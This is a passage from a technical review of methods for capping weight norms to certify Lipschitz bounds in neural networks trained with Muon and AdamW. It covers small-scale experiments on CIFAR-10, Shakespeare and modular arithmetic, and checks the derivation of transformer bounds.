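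The matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1, and its matrix sign O is the identity. With a cap of β = 2, βO − W has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0). This matrix is its own matrix sign, and multiplying it by its transpose gives the identity. The formula becomes ½(2I + W − I) = ½(I + W), which has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) and singular values 2 and 1. This lowers the larger singular value to the cap and leaves the smaller one unchanged, whereas spectral normalization would have reduced the smaller one to 0.67.

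A rearranged version computes the second matrix sign on a square matrix whose side length equals the smaller dimension of W. This saves time when one dimension is much larger than the other, as in MLP blocks.

The hard cap formula is exact only if the matrix sign is computed exactly. Muon's polynomial only approximates the sign, and the error doesn't shrink with the learning rate. Once the updates become smaller than this error, it can build up from step to step. Newhouse and colleagues give this as the weakness of the hard cap when training ends with a learning rate of zero, and it is why they tied the strength of the soft cap to the learning rate.

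A gentler variant, spectrally clipped weight decay, shrinks only the part of a singular value that lies above a threshold β. Singular values up to β stay as they are, and a larger one becomes (1 − λ)σ + λβ. In matrix form this is (1 − λ)W plus λ times the hard cap of W. (Here λ is the full fraction removed at each step, without the factor of η.) If the correction comes after the update, the balance is

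σ = (1 − λ)(σ + η) + λβ

which gives σ = β + η(1 − λ)/λ. With β = 1, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the norm can reach 1.09. As the learning rate falls to zero, the limit falls to β, whatever the value of λ. Ordinary weight decay needs λ = 1 for a limit of 1, whereas the clipped version can use mild decay throughout and still finish with a norm close to 1. With λ = 1, it is the hard cap.

### What the corrections cost

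A member of the group counted arithmetic operations to estimate how much computation the matrix-sign methods add when training a speedrun model with 140 million parameters. Muon already needs one matrix sign per weight matrix for its update, which adds about 1% to the computation of a training step. The hard cap needs two more matrix signs and a few multiplications, which add about 2.1%. Spectrally clipped weight decay adds the same amount, because nearly all of its computation is the hard cap.

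A third version places W and its transpose in the off-diagonal blocks of a larger symmetric matrix, computes the matrix sign of the whole once, and reads the capped weights from the blocks of the result. Its overhead is about 5.9% when only the distinct blocks are stored and multiplied, compared with 7.8% for the full matrix. The extra computation avoids feeding one approximate matrix sign into another, which can fail in low precision when the weights are large.

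By the same way of counting, the soft cap should take about a quarter as many operations as one matrix sign, because it applies two cubic polynomials where the matrix sign applies five polynomials of degree five. Spectral normalization takes even fewer, since it only multiplies vectors by the matrix. The running time also depends on how efficiently the hardware handles each kind of operation.

### Where the guarantee leaks

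All the limits for Muon assume that each update has norm at most η. In their smaller experiments, Newhouse and colleagues chose a polynomial that never pushes a singular value above 1. The coefficients for the 145-million-parameter models can push singular values about 14.5% above 1, so the norm of an update can exceed η.

Under plain weight decay, the excess would raise the cap in proportion, and λ = 1 would allow a norm of about 1.145. The soft cap is less sensitive because its correction rises so steeply. With α = 0.058 and updates of 0.01145 instead of 0.01, the norm could reach 1.027 before the two effects balanced. To prevent this overshoot, the group gave the solver an update norm of η × 1.14502 × 1.05, where the factor of 1.05 leaves room for rounding errors. In the example, this larger update norm raises α from 0.058 to about 0.064. The rounding errors matter because the group ran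 the corrections for these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Using bfloat16 slightly improved the results.

Spectral normalization has a different weak point, the measurement of the largest singular value. The usual method is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, turning the vector towards the direction the matrix stretches most. For the matrix W above, whose largest singular value is 3, the starting vector (1, 0) gives an estimate of 2.24. After one round, the vector points along (5, 4) and the estimate is 2.98.

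The estimate can approach the largest singular value only from below, because the matrix stretches no vector by more than that. Dividing the matrix by an estimate that is too small leaves its norm above the cap. Convergence is also slow when several singular values are close to the largest, which can easily happen when training keeps pushing the norm up to the cap.

Newhouse and colleagues used two rounds per step in their large models, and the norms exceeded the stated cap by around 10%. The models with bounds of 10 and 10^264 both used this method. If both matrices in an MLP block are 10% over, the block's bound is 21% higher than the nominal cap implies. A certificate for such a model must therefore be computed from the matrices' actual norms. More rounds would shrink the excess with little extra computation.

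### Fixing the norm inside the update

In all seven methods, the update first pushes the weights past the cap and a correction then pulls them back. Zhao (2026), in *Towards a Principled Muon under μP*, objects that dividing the whole matrix by its norm also rescales the update that the optimizer has just made, so the step no longer has its intended size. (μP is a set of rules for keeping a learning rate usable across model widths.)

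Zhao's optimizer, Muon++, finds the direction in which the weight matrix stretches vectors most and removes it from the momentum before taking the matrix sign. The update then can't change the largest singular value, but the others can still grow by up to the step size. The norm therefore stays fixed only if the largest singular value exceeds the second-largest by at least the step size.

Zhao expects this to be enough for hidden widths up to about 4,096 at small learning rates. In very large matrices the gap can vanish, and Zhao gives a second version that also rescales the weights. The semi-orthogonal starting weights that Newhouse and colleagues used have no gap, because their singular values are all equal.

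The other route is to keep every singular value at 1 and choose updates that respect this from the start. Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds*, a technical post from an AI company, develops such a method under the name manifold Muon. A tall or square matrix W has all its singular values equal to 1 when WᵀW is the identity. After an update A, the product becomes

(W + A)ᵀ(W + A) = I + (AᵀW + WᵀA) + AᵀA

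Manifold Muon keeps every singular value of a weight matrix W at 1, so that WᵀW = I. At each step, it chooses the update A that most reduces the loss, to first order, among those with spectral norm at most η and WᵀA + AᵀW = 0. The updated matrix then satisfies (W + A)ᵀ(W + A) = I + AᵀA, so no singular value can exceed √(1 + η²). With η = 0.01, this limit is 1.00005, compared with 1.01 for an ordinary Muon update. Applying the matrix sign function then returns every singular value to 1.

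Manifold Muon restricts the weights in the same way as the projection method, so the matrix still can't stretch one direction more than another. Its advantage is that the learning rate almost exactly equals the distance the weights move. In a test on a small image classifier, trained for three passes through the data with three random seeds, manifold Muon was more accurate than AdamW and left the singular values close to 1. Each step took longer because finding the update requires an inner loop that computes a matrix sign on each iteration.

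## Choosing a constraint and an optimizer from small-scale tests

Newhouse and colleagues compared the seven corrections on small networks before training their largest models, because theory alone can't determine which one reduces accuracy the least.

### Image classifiers on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 color photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three color values per pixel, so a network receives 3,072 numbers. The group trained MLPs on CIFAR-10 with three weight matrices, a width of 256, ReLU activations and no bias terms. The network's Lipschitz bound is the product of the three matrices' RMS-to-RMS norms. If every norm is capped at 6, the bound is at most 6³ = 216.

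Each run made 50 passes through the training images in batches of 512, or about 4,900 updates, while the learning rate fell linearly to zero. The group tried all seven corrections with Muon, and all but the soft and hard caps with AdamW.

| | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rates | 16 values from 0.00001 to 0.32 | 16 values from 0.01 to 10 (0.001 to 1 for the hammer with caps of 1 to 3) |
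| Weight decay | 10 values from 0.01 to 1 | 10 values from 0.001 to 1 |
| Spectral weight decay | 10 values from 0.01 to 1 | 10 values from 0.01 to 1 |
| Weight caps | 2 to 8 | 4 to 10 (1 to 10 for the hammer) |
| Stated number of runs | 682 | 928 |

The AdamW settings multiply out to 656 runs, 26 fewer than the stated number, so the description probably omits a few. The effective learning rates were a third of the listed values because the software scaled them down.

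Muon reached lower losses at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. Weight decay and spectral normalization allow the fairest comparisons, because the group used both corrections with both optimizers. With either correction, switching from AdamW to Muon lowered the loss achievable at a given bound. The hammer was the only correction that made AdamW competitive.

A likely reason is that a Lipschitz bound depends only on the largest singular value of each matrix. Suppose the squared singular values of a 256 × 256 matrix add up to 256. If all the singular values are equal, each is 1. If only four are nonzero and those four are equal, each is 8. The typical entry is the same size in both cases, but the second matrix contributes eight times as much to the bound. AdamW's updates tend to be concentrated in a few directions like this, while Muon's are spread out. Newhouse and colleagues suggest another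 reason, which is that weight decay becomes a strict cap only when the size of each update is limited.

Comparisons between optimizers are easy to confound. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing comparisons with Muon often include QK norm, weight decay or a learning-rate treatment specific to one optimizer. The CIFAR-10 sweep avoids some of this by matching the architecture and tuning the learning rate separately for each optimizer. But the ranges of caps differ, and no results are reported for AdamW with caps above 8 or for most Muon methods with caps below 4.

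Among the Muon runs, the group picked the most accurate setting for each correction and compared it with Muon and ordinary weight decay, their baseline:

| Correction | Best setting | Learning rate | Accuracy relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | λ = 0.1 | 1.585 | Baseline |
| Spectral normalization | Cap of 6 | 1.0 | Within 1 point |
| Spectral soft cap | Cap of 6 | 0.398 | Within 1 point |
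| Spectral hard cap | Cap of 5 | 0.631 | Within 1 point |
| Projection to equal singular values | Cap of 5 | 1.0 | Within 4 points |
| Spectral hammer | Cap of 4 | 0.398 | Within 4 points |
| Spectral weight decay | Strength of 0.05 | 0.157 | Within 4 points |

Spectral normalization and the two caps also had Lipschitz bounds below the baseline's. The hammer did not keep the weights within its limit, so its bound could not have been known before training.

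These rankings are based on the best runs, because the group divided the range of Lipschitz bounds into bins and plotted only the lowest loss each method reached in each bin. A method with more runs in a bin has more chances to reach a low loss by luck. If random variation in the loss follows a bell curve, the best of 20 equally good runs will on average be 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, while the best of two will be only 0.6 below. The group used a single random seed, so the sweep gives no estimate of that variation. They also used CIFAR-10's standard split, which has only a training set and a test set, so they seem to have chosen the best runs on the same images they used to score them.

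The evidence is therefore enough to rule out methods that trail by several points, but not to rank spectral normalization against the soft cap or the hard cap. The tests also used fixed-size images and a network without attention or residual connections, so the methods could rank differently on a transformer.

### Attacking two of the classifiers

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an image that makes a network misclassify it. Newhouse and colleagues attacked two MLPs that they had trained for 20 passes instead of 50. They trained one with AdamW, using a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0081. Its Lipschitz bound was 7,618.8. They trained the other with Muon and the soft cap, using a cap of 3 and a learning rate of 0.23. Its bound was 15.2, below 27, the largest bound that three norms of 3 would allow.

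Both networks classified about 45% of unaltered images correctly. The group then attacked both networks on 2,000 test images, gradually increasing the maximum Euclidean length of the change to each image. The Muon network kept more of its accuracy than the AdamW network as the changes grew. Its confidence in the correct class started lower but fell slowly, while the AdamW network's dropped abruptly.

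This is measured robustness. A failed attack shows only that one search found no harmful change, and a better search might find one. A certified radius would rule out every harmful change up to a given size.

The two bounds can be turned into certified radii, although the group did not do this. The networks have 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, so converting an RMS bound to Euclidean length means multiplying it by √(10/3,072), or 0.057. The bounds become 0.87 for the Muon network and 435 for the AdamW network. If the top score leads by 1, the rule from the introduction guarantees the Muon network's answer against changes shorter than 0.58, and the AdamW network's against changes shorter than 0.0012. (These lengths are on the scale of the numbers that the network receives, after any rescaling of the pixels.)

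Real images have different leads, so a full test would calculate the radius for every image. It would then report the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the chosen change. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, 2024) reports this share, called certifiable robust accuracy, alongside training time and memory use. Without it, the 500-fold difference between the two bounds is hard to interpret, because dividing all of a network's scores by 500 would divide both its bound and every lead by 500, leaving each certified radius unchanged.

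The two networks also differ in both optimizer and constraint, so the test doesn't show which one caused the improvement. Attacking a Muon network with weight decay and an AdamW network with spectral normalization would help separate the two effects. Both networks were also less accurate than the best ones in the sweep, which classified nearly 60% of images correctly. At that level, robustness could require a larger loss of accuracy.

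### A small transformer on Shakespeare

To test whether the results carried over to attention, the group trained transformers with about 2 million parameters on a million characters of Shakespeare. They used weight decay and spectral normalization with both AdamW and Muon, the hammer only with AdamW, and the soft cap only with Muon. The caps ran from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.2, and the group tried 16 learning rates with AdamW and 12 with Muon. They report 800 runs in total, but the listed settings multiply out to 896.

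Models trained with Muon again had both lower losses and lower Lipschitz bounds. One model with a bound under 2 reached an accuracy of 60% and a loss of 1.29. The lowest loss in the sweep was 1.20, from a model with a bound of 6.02. For comparison, the group cites a loss of 1.47 from a public baseline by Andrej Karpathy.

| | Model with a bound under 2 | Karpathy's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.29 | 1.47 |
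| Perplexity | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Optimizer | Muon | AdamW |
| Width | 256 | 384 |
| Pairs of attention and MLP blocks | 3 | 6 |
| Training steps | 2,000 | 5,000 |

The comparison does not show that the Lipschitz bound caused the difference, because the optimizer, model size and training length changed too. The group also searched hundreds of settings, and noted that Karpathy's baseline may not be carefully tuned. The baseline's larger size and longer training could have helped or hurt it. Both models trained on batches of 64 sequences of 256 characters, but the baseline trained for longer, so it saw the equivalent of the whole text about 80 times, compared with about 30 for the smaller model. A large model that sees the same text so often can memorize it and do worse on new text.

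The sweep is a better comparison because it includes models trained with ordinary weight decay in the same code. Newhouse and colleagues report that their best losses on CIFAR-10 and Shakespeare came from models with an enforced bound, and they suggest this could mean faster training. The same caution about picking the best of many runs applies.

Repeating the result also requires tuning that has little to do with weight caps. The group set the relative learning rates so that about 95% of the learning happened in the transformer blocks. They also normalized the gradient of each character's embedding separately, which can turn a small leftover gradient for a rare character into a full-sized step. To prevent this, they limited the magnification to a factor of 16. Across eight seeds, however, they found no significant difference between limits from 1 to 65,536.

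One unusual setting halves the learning rate with each residual layer, counting back from the last, so earlier layers learn more slowly. If this applies to each of the six residual connections, the first block learns at 1/32 of the rate of the last. The group needed this setting to reach its reported losses but doesn't know why.

The group has released the transformer with the best accuracy. *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks* describes the model's training data as "word-level", which conflicts with the paper. This looks like a mistake, because a loss near 1.2 is typical of predicting characters and would be remarkably low for words. The released model may be the one with the lowest loss rather than the one with a bound under 2.

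### How a bound under 2 fits a cap near 2

Newhouse and colleagues say that the model with a Lipschitz bound under 2 needed a weight cap of around 2. These numbers appear inconsistent. If both matrices in an MLP block had norm 2, the block would have a bound of 4. The model has six residual connections, each of which adds 5/6 of its input to 1/6 of its block's output, so every MLP block would multiply the network's bound by 5/6 + 4/6 = 1.5. The three MLP blocks alone would raise the bound to about 3.4, before counting the attention blocks or the output matrix.

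So some of the matrices must have finished training with norms well below the cap, and the bound must be calculated from their actual norms. Even the looser bound of 4 in Newhouse's thesis would require norms below 2 once attention is counted. The training setup could explain the small norms. The group set the last matrix in each block to zero at the start, and the halved learning rates would have slowed the growth of its norm in the early blocks.

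This explanation is a guess because the paper doesn't list the norms of individual matrices. Repeating the run and measuring them would settle it. A bound calculated from the final norms is still valid, but it is tighter than any bound the cap could have guaranteed before training. This model therefore doesn't show that one can choose a bound of 2 in advance and then reach 60% accuracy.

A model with such a small bound can still make confident predictions. The model has no bias terms, so an input of zeros gives scores of zero. Its embeddings have an RMS norm of at most 1, so the bound keeps the RMS norm of the scores below 2. The Shakespeare text uses 65 different characters, each with its own score. If the RMS norm of the scores were 2 and all but one were zero, the remaining score would be 2√65, or about 16, and the softmax would give that character nearly all the probability.

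### Sudden generalization in modular arithmetic

A member of the group also tested how several constraints affect grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, learns to solve new ones. The tasks were addition and multiplication modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing by 113. Each task has only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Earlier work had linked slow grokking to weights that grow without limit under Adam, so capping the weights might speed it up.

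The networks were two-layer MLPs of width 200 with GeLU activations. Their input was a 113-entry embedding for each of the two numbers in the problem. All storage and arithmetic used bfloat16, so the test also checked whether the corrections work in low precision. The experimenter trained each configuration with 64 random seeds, kept only configurations that grokked with every seed, and reported medians for the best of them.

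With Muon and no constraints, the networks failed to grok within 1,000 steps. They also failed when the matrix sign forced all the singular values of each weight matrix to be equal, which fits that method's lower accuracy on CIFAR-10. Capping only the RMS norm of the embeddings at 1 made them grok after a median of 227 steps for addition and 233 for multiplication.

The weight matrices could still grow, however, and the resulting Lipschitz bounds were four to five orders of magnitude larger than with constraints on the matrices. These constraints (spectral normalization, the hard cap and spectrally clipped weight decay) all led to grokking within 1,000 steps. Stronger clipped weight decay lowered the bounds but slowed grokking.

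The results are preliminary, but they use 64 seeds, so chance is less likely to explain them than the CIFAR-10 sweep's results. They suggest that limiting the embeddings accounts for much of the speed, while constraining the matrices mainly lowers the bound. The post's results don't include the soft cap, so they don't show how it behaves with every operation in bfloat16. Arithmetic modulo 113 is also very different from language, and a constraint that helps a network find an exact rule may not help it predict text.

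### Which constraint to use

The right choice depends on whether the bound has to be known before training or can be calculated afterwards. The small-scale tests and the guarantees from the previous section point to these choices:

| Optimizer and purpose | Constraint | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, with a fixed cap and a learning rate that falls to zero | Spectral soft cap | The solver must use the true maximum size of an update |
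| Muon, with a simple correction and little extra computation | Spectral normalization | Too few rounds of power iteration leave norms above the cap |
| Muon, with as little change as possible to singular values below the cap | Spectral hard cap | Errors in the matrix sign can build up once updates become very small |
| Muon, with no new code | Weight decay of 1/cap | Shrinks every singular value |
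| AdamW, with a fixed cap | Spectral normalization | Higher loss at a given bound than with Muon |
| AdamW, with the best loss at a bound measured after training | Spectral hammer | Doesn't guarantee the cap |
| Muon, for fast learning on a small arithmetic task | Cap on the embeddings alone | Very large Lipschitz bound |

Weight decay is a reasonable starting point for anyone already using Muon. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen et al., 2026) also derives the limit that weight decay puts on the spectral norm, by treating Muon as one of a wider family of optimizers called Lion-K.

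The hard cap can fail when a matrix's norm starts far above the cap. In a test on random 1,024 × 4,096 matrices with a cap of 1, the version that uses two matrix signs began to fail at a norm of 100, while the version that uses a single, larger matrix sign still worked. Applying the correction from the first training step avoids the problem, because the norm never gets far above the cap.

None of the tests gives a rule for choosing the cap itself. The best caps were 5 or 6 for the accurate image classifiers and around 2 for the Shakespeare model with a bound under 2. An image classifier's bound is the product of only three norms, while a transformer has several matrices in every block, so a cap that gives a modest bound for one can give a far larger one for the other. Newhouse and colleagues found their caps by sweeping, and a new architecture will need its own sweep.

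## Computing the bound for the whole network

A transformer's Lipschitz bound does not follow directly from its weight caps, because the bound on an attention block also depends on how large the block's inputs can be, which depends on every earlier block. A network's exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute, so Newhouse and colleagues compute an upper bound instead. They bound each part separately, then combine these bounds by multiplying and adding them.

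### The procedure

The calculation goes through the network once and keeps two running numbers. A is the largest RMS norm that any token vector can have at the current point, and K is the Lipschitz bound of everything up to that point. All the weight norms are RMS-to-RMS norms. The weight of a block's output in the residual average is α, which is 1/24 in the large model. (It has nothing to do with the α of the soft cap.)

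1. Start with A = 1 and K = 1. Every embedding has an RMS norm of at most 1, and the certificate measures shifts in the embeddings.
2. At an attention block, the queries, keys and values have norms of at most ‖W_Q‖A, ‖W_K‖A and ‖W_V‖A. Theorem C.1, proved below, turns these three limits into a bound T for the attention function. The bound for the whole block is K_block = ⅓ · ‖W_O‖ · T · (‖W_Q‖ + ‖W_K‖ + ‖W_V‖), where W_O is the matrix that multiplies attention's output.
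3. At an MLP block, K_block = ‖W_in‖ · ‖W_out‖, because the rescaled GeLU between the two matrices has a Lipschitz constant of 1.
4. At the residual connection after either kind of block, replace K with (1 − α)K + αK · K_block.
5. Replace A with (1 − α)A + αB, where B is the largest norm the block's output can have. For attention, B = ⅓ · ‖W_O‖ · ‖W_V‖ · A. For an MLP, B = ‖W_in‖ · ‖W_out‖ · A/1.1289.
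6. After the last block, multiply K by the norm of the output matrix and by the final logit scale, the fixed factor that multiplies the scores.

Step 4 is the addition rule. If the embeddings shift by δ, the vectors entering the block shift by at most Kδ. The direct path multiplies that shift by 1 − α, and the path through the block multiplies it by at most αK_block.

Step 5 uses two facts about vector lengths. Attention averages the value vectors, so its output can't be longer than the longest of them. GeLU multiplies each entry by a number between 0 and 1, so it never lengthens a vector, and dividing by 1.1289 shortens the vector further.

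A small example has one attention block followed by one MLP block, with α = 1/2 and every matrix norm equal to 2. The queries, keys and values have norms of at most 2, so Theorem C.1 gives T = 4. The attention block's bound is ⅓ × 2 × 4 × 6 = 16, so K becomes ½ + ½ × 16 = 8.5. The limit A rises only to ½ + ½ × 4/3 = 1.17. The MLP block's bound is 4, which multiplies K by 2.5 to give 21.25, and A rises to 2.65. In a second attention block, T would be 28 instead of 4, even though the matrix norms would still be 2.

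The procedure works with either the weight caps, which give a certificate before training, or the measured norms of a trained model's matrices.

Using a separate norm for each matrix also makes this bound tighter than LipsFormer's, which uses the largest weight norm across all the residual blocks. Suppose one of 12 MLP blocks has two matrices of norm 2 and every other matrix in the network has norm 1. With separate norms, that block multiplies K by (23 + 4)/24 = 1.125. If the matrices in all 12 MLP blocks were treated as having norm 2, the blocks would together multiply K by 4.1.

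### Theorem C.1 and its proof

Large and colleagues proved a Lipschitz bound of 1 for attention when the queries, keys and values have norms of at most 1. Newhouse and colleagues extended the result to inputs of any limited size.

Let |q|, |k| and |v| be the largest RMS norms that the query, key and value vectors can have, and let |Δq|, |Δk| and |Δv| be the sizes of their shifts in the max-token RMS norm. The theorem is that attention with scores divided by d moves its output by at most

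max(1, |v| · max(|q|, |k|)) × (|Δq| + |Δk| + |Δv|)

The proof starts with very small shifts. Attention's output at position i is the sum over j of w_ij v_j, where w_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. By the product rule, the output's shift has two parts:

Σ_j w_ij Δv_j + Σ_j Δw_ij v_j

The first part is a weighted average of the value shifts, so its size is at most |Δv|. The second part is at most |v| times Σ_j |Δw_ij|, the total change in the weights. The remaining step is to bound that total.

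The score of position j is s_ij = q_i · k_j / d, and softmax turns scores into weights. Its derivative is

Δw_ij = w_ij (Δs_ij − Σ_m w_im Δs_im)

So a weight rises only if its own score rises by more than the average score does. If only the query shifts, Δs_ij = Δq_i · k_j / d, and the formula becomes

Δw_ij = w_ij Δq_i · (k_j − k̄) / d

where k̄ is the weighted average of the keys. A dot product divided by d is never larger than the product of the two RMS norms (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The weights therefore change by a total of at most |Δq| times the average distance between a key and k̄. An average distance is at most the root-mean-square distance. The square of that is the average squared norm of the keys minus the squared norm of k̄, which is at most |k|². The total change is therefore at most |k| · |Δq|.

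If only the keys shift, the same argument with q_i and Δk_j gives a total of at most |q| · |Δk|. Putting the parts together, the output shifts by at most

|Δv| + |v| · |k| · |Δq| + |v| · |q| · |Δk|

None of the three coefficients exceeds max(1, |v| · max(|q|, |k|)), which proves the theorem for small shifts. A large shift can be split into many small steps along a straight line. Every point on the line has norms within the limits, because an average of two vectors is never longer than the longer of the two. The bound therefore applies to each step, and the steps add up to the whole shift. The mask that blocks attention to later tokens doesn't affect the argument, since it only sets some of the weights to 0.

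The values, queries and keys are all proportional to the activations, so the product |v| · max(|q|, |k|) grows with the square of the activation norm. Doubling the activations can make attention four times as sensitive. By contrast, the bound for an MLP block is the same for inputs of any size.

The true sensitivity can also grow with the square, so a more careful proof couldn't remove it from the bound. In the earlier example of Kim and colleagues' result, with tokens at 0, s and −s, moving the first token moved the first output (2s² + 1)/3 times as far. The three-term bound for that example is 2s² + 1, so the true sensitivity is a third of the bound for every s.

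The theorem replaces three coefficients with their maximum, which makes it simpler but slightly looser. When the activations are large, the value term hardly matters and the other two terms make up two thirds of the theorem's bound. Keeping the three terms separate would therefore reduce each attention block's bound by about a third. Over 12 attention blocks, this would lower the total bound by a factor of about 100, which is small compared with the totals that follow.

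### Every norm at 1

If every matrix in the large model has a norm of 1, every block has a bound of 1, and the residual averaging keeps K at 1 through all 24 connections. A final logit scale of 8 raises the certificate to 8.

Newhouse and colleagues used this cap and this logit scale for their most tightly bounded large model, and they report a bound of under 10. The gap between 8 and 10 leaves some room for norms above the cap, which the model's spectral normalization allows. However, if every norm is 10% too high, at 1.1, including the output matrix's, the procedure gives about 11. The reported bound can still be right if some of the norms finished closer to 1, but only a list of the actual norms would confirm it.

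### Every norm at 16 or 8

The model that matches the speedrun's accuracy has a norm cap of 16. If every norm equals 16, each attention block's output can be 16 × 16/3 = 85.3 times as large as its input, and the residual connection multiplies A by (23 + 85.3)/24 = 4.5. An MLP block's output can be 227 times as large as its input, which multiplies A by 10.4. Each pair of blocks therefore multiplies A by 47.

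For the Lipschitz bound, T = 16A × 16A = 256A², and the attention block's bound is ⅓ × 16 × 48 × 256A² = 65,536A². After averaging, K grows by a factor of about 2,731A² at each attention block and by a factor of (23 + 256)/24 = 11.6 at each MLP block. The table shows how both numbers change through the network.

| Pairs of attention and MLP blocks | Activation limit A | Lipschitz bound K |
|---|---|---|
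| 1 | 47 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 10^5 | 3 × 10^23 |
| 6 | 10^10 | 10^77 |
| 9 | 10^15 | 10^161 |
| 12 | 10^20 | 5 × 10^274 |

If the activations had stayed at norm 1, the same weights would have given a bound of only 10^54. The remaining factor of 10^220 comes from A², which grows from pair to pair. The first pair multiplies K by about 32,000 and the last by about 10^41.

This also makes the bound very sensitive to depth. A model with twice as many blocks would have α = 1/48, so each block would contribute half as much, but with every norm at 16, the bound would still be about 10^755. Newhouse and colleagues list this growth with depth as a limitation of their method.

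Repeating the calculation at a cap of 8 gives these totals:

| Every norm equal to | Bound if activations stayed at norm 1 | Further factor from growing activations | Total | Reported bound with spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8, including the logit scale | Under 10 |
| 8 | 10^33.5 | 10^104 | 3 × 10^137 | 10^134 |
| 16 | 10^54 | 10^221 | 5 × 10^274 | 10^264 |

The totals for 8 and 16 leave out the output layer. Including an output matrix at the cap and a logit scale of 8 would multiply each total by roughly 100.

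The hand calculations are close to the reported figures for numbers this large, and small differences in the norms are enough to explain the gaps. At a cap of 16, reducing every norm by 1% shrinks the bound by a factor of more than 100. A uniform norm of about 15.3 would give a bound of 10^264, and at a cap of 8, a uniform norm of about 7.8 would give 10^134.

The correction method strongly affects the bound. For two more models with a cap of 8, Newhouse and colleagues report a bound of 10^110 with the soft cap and 10^105 with the hard cap. These bounds correspond to uniform norms of about 6.7 and 6.5, so both methods seem to have left the weight norms well below the cap. The large difference between bounds at the same cap also suggests that the group computed them from the actual norms.

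The bounds reported for spectral normalization are harder to explain. If every norm were 10% above the cap, as is typical for this method, the computed bounds would be 10^154 at a cap of 8 and 10^296 at a cap of 16, or 20 and 32 powers of ten above the reported ones. Perhaps only some matrices exceeded the cap and others stayed well under it, or perhaps the code that computed the reported bounds differs from the procedure here.

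The abstract of Newhouse's thesis gives 10^274, the same power of ten as the hand calculation. This may be a coincidence, because the thesis gives 600 for the tightly bounded model, which is far from 8.

Adding the logarithms of the factors is safer than multiplying the factors directly, because K can overflow. A 32-bit floating-point number can't exceed about 3 × 10^38, and K would pass that limit within the first five pairs of blocks. A 64-bit number can reach about 10^308, which is enough for the reported models but not for much deeper ones.

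### Checking the printed derivation

The procedure above differs from the paper's printed formulas in a few places. Some of the differences make the printed bound too large, though still valid. Others make it too small, so it may not be a valid bound.

The first error is in the MLP blocks, where Newhouse and colleagues divide the MLP's Lipschitz bound by 1.1289 and so count the rescaling of GeLU twice. They probably made this mistake because the second division is correct for activation norms, since the rescaled GeLU shortens vectors by at least that factor. With every norm at 1, the extra division lowers the network's bound from 8 to about 7.6, or 6%. With every norm at 16, it lowers the bound by a factor of 3.8.

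The printed rule for activation norms also leaves out attention's factor of 1/3, multiplying only the norms of W_V and W_O. The omission has no effect when every norm is 1, but when every norm is 16, A could reach 10^25 instead of 10^20. Because every later attention block squares A, the network's bound would rise by 54 powers of ten, to about 10^329. The reported 10^264 would then require norms around 12, well below the cap. It seems more likely that the code includes the factor.

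Another possible problem is the scale of the attention scores. The large models are supposed to divide scores by d, but Newhouse and colleagues treated the scale as a setting to tune, so the theorem needs a version for any scale factor s. A score is then s(q_i · k_j), which is at most s·d times the product of the RMS norms. Each step of the proof that involves the scores picks up this factor, and the bound becomes

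max(1, s · d · |v| · max(|q|, |k|))

With s = 1/d, this reduces to Theorem C.1. The printed extension appears to absorb the scale into the queries and keys without rescaling their shifts. Splitting the scale evenly between the queries and keys multiplies both the vectors and their shifts by √(s·d). Leaving out the factor on the shifts gives √(s·d) in the bound instead of s·d.

The difference matters only when s·d isn't 1. With d = 128 and the usual division by √d, s·d is 11.3 and its square root is 3.4. In a network with every norm at 1 and a logit scale of 8, the correct version gives a bound of about 170, while the incorrect version gives about 16. At norms of 16, the incorrect bound would be too low by a factor of about a million. If s·d is below 1, the incorrect bound is too large.

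Finally, the theorem describes a single head. Applying it to several heads requires the norms within each head, but a weight cap limits only the norm of the whole vector. Suppose there are two heads, and one token's value shifts only in head 1's half of the vector while another's shifts only in head 2's half. If each shift has an RMS norm of 1 overall, it has a norm of √2 within its half. At a position where head 1 attends only to the first token and head 2 only to the second, the output receives both shifts and moves by √2, although no value vector moved by more than 1. If the values themselves are close to zero, applying the theorem's formula to the whole-vector norms would wrongly give a bound of 1.

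With h heads, the norm within a head can be √h times the norm of the whole vector. Working through the proof with this allowance gives an output shift of at most

√h · |Δv| + h · |v| · |k| · |Δq| + h · |v| · |q| · |Δk|

With four heads, as in the Shakespeare models, the allowance raises the certificate of the 24-connection network from 8 to about 20 when every norm is 1. This figure is cautious because it is calculated as if every head's worst case happened at once. Capping the weights can't remove the problem, because even a square query matrix whose singular values all equal 1 contains a slice for each head with an RMS-to-RMS norm of √h.

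The effects of these points on the hand calculations are:

| Point | Every norm at 1 | Every norm at 16 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP bound divided by 1.1289 again | 6% too low | Too low by a factor of 3.8 |
| Factor of 1/3 missing from the activation limit | None | Too high by 54 powers of ten |
| Score scale applied to queries and keys but not to their shifts | None when dividing by d; 16 instead of 170 when dividing by √d | None when dividing by d; too low by 6 powers of ten when dividing by √d |
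| Whole-vector norms used with four heads | 8 instead of 20 | Too low by about 40 powers of ten |

The reported bounds may still be correct. The group computed them with a program, which may be right where the printed formulas are wrong, so each of these points first has to be checked against the released code. The residual averaging probably counts connections rather than layers. Counting the 12 layers would make the averaging weight 1/12, and with every norm at 16 the bound would be about 10^352. The reported figure fits a weight of 1/24 much better.

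Anyone recalculating the bound could start with the Shakespeare transformer, whose trained weights are available through *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks*. The collection has no 145-million-parameter models, so checking the figures of 10 and 10^264 would require retraining those models and recording the norm of every matrix, head by head.

### What a bound of 10 means for a prediction

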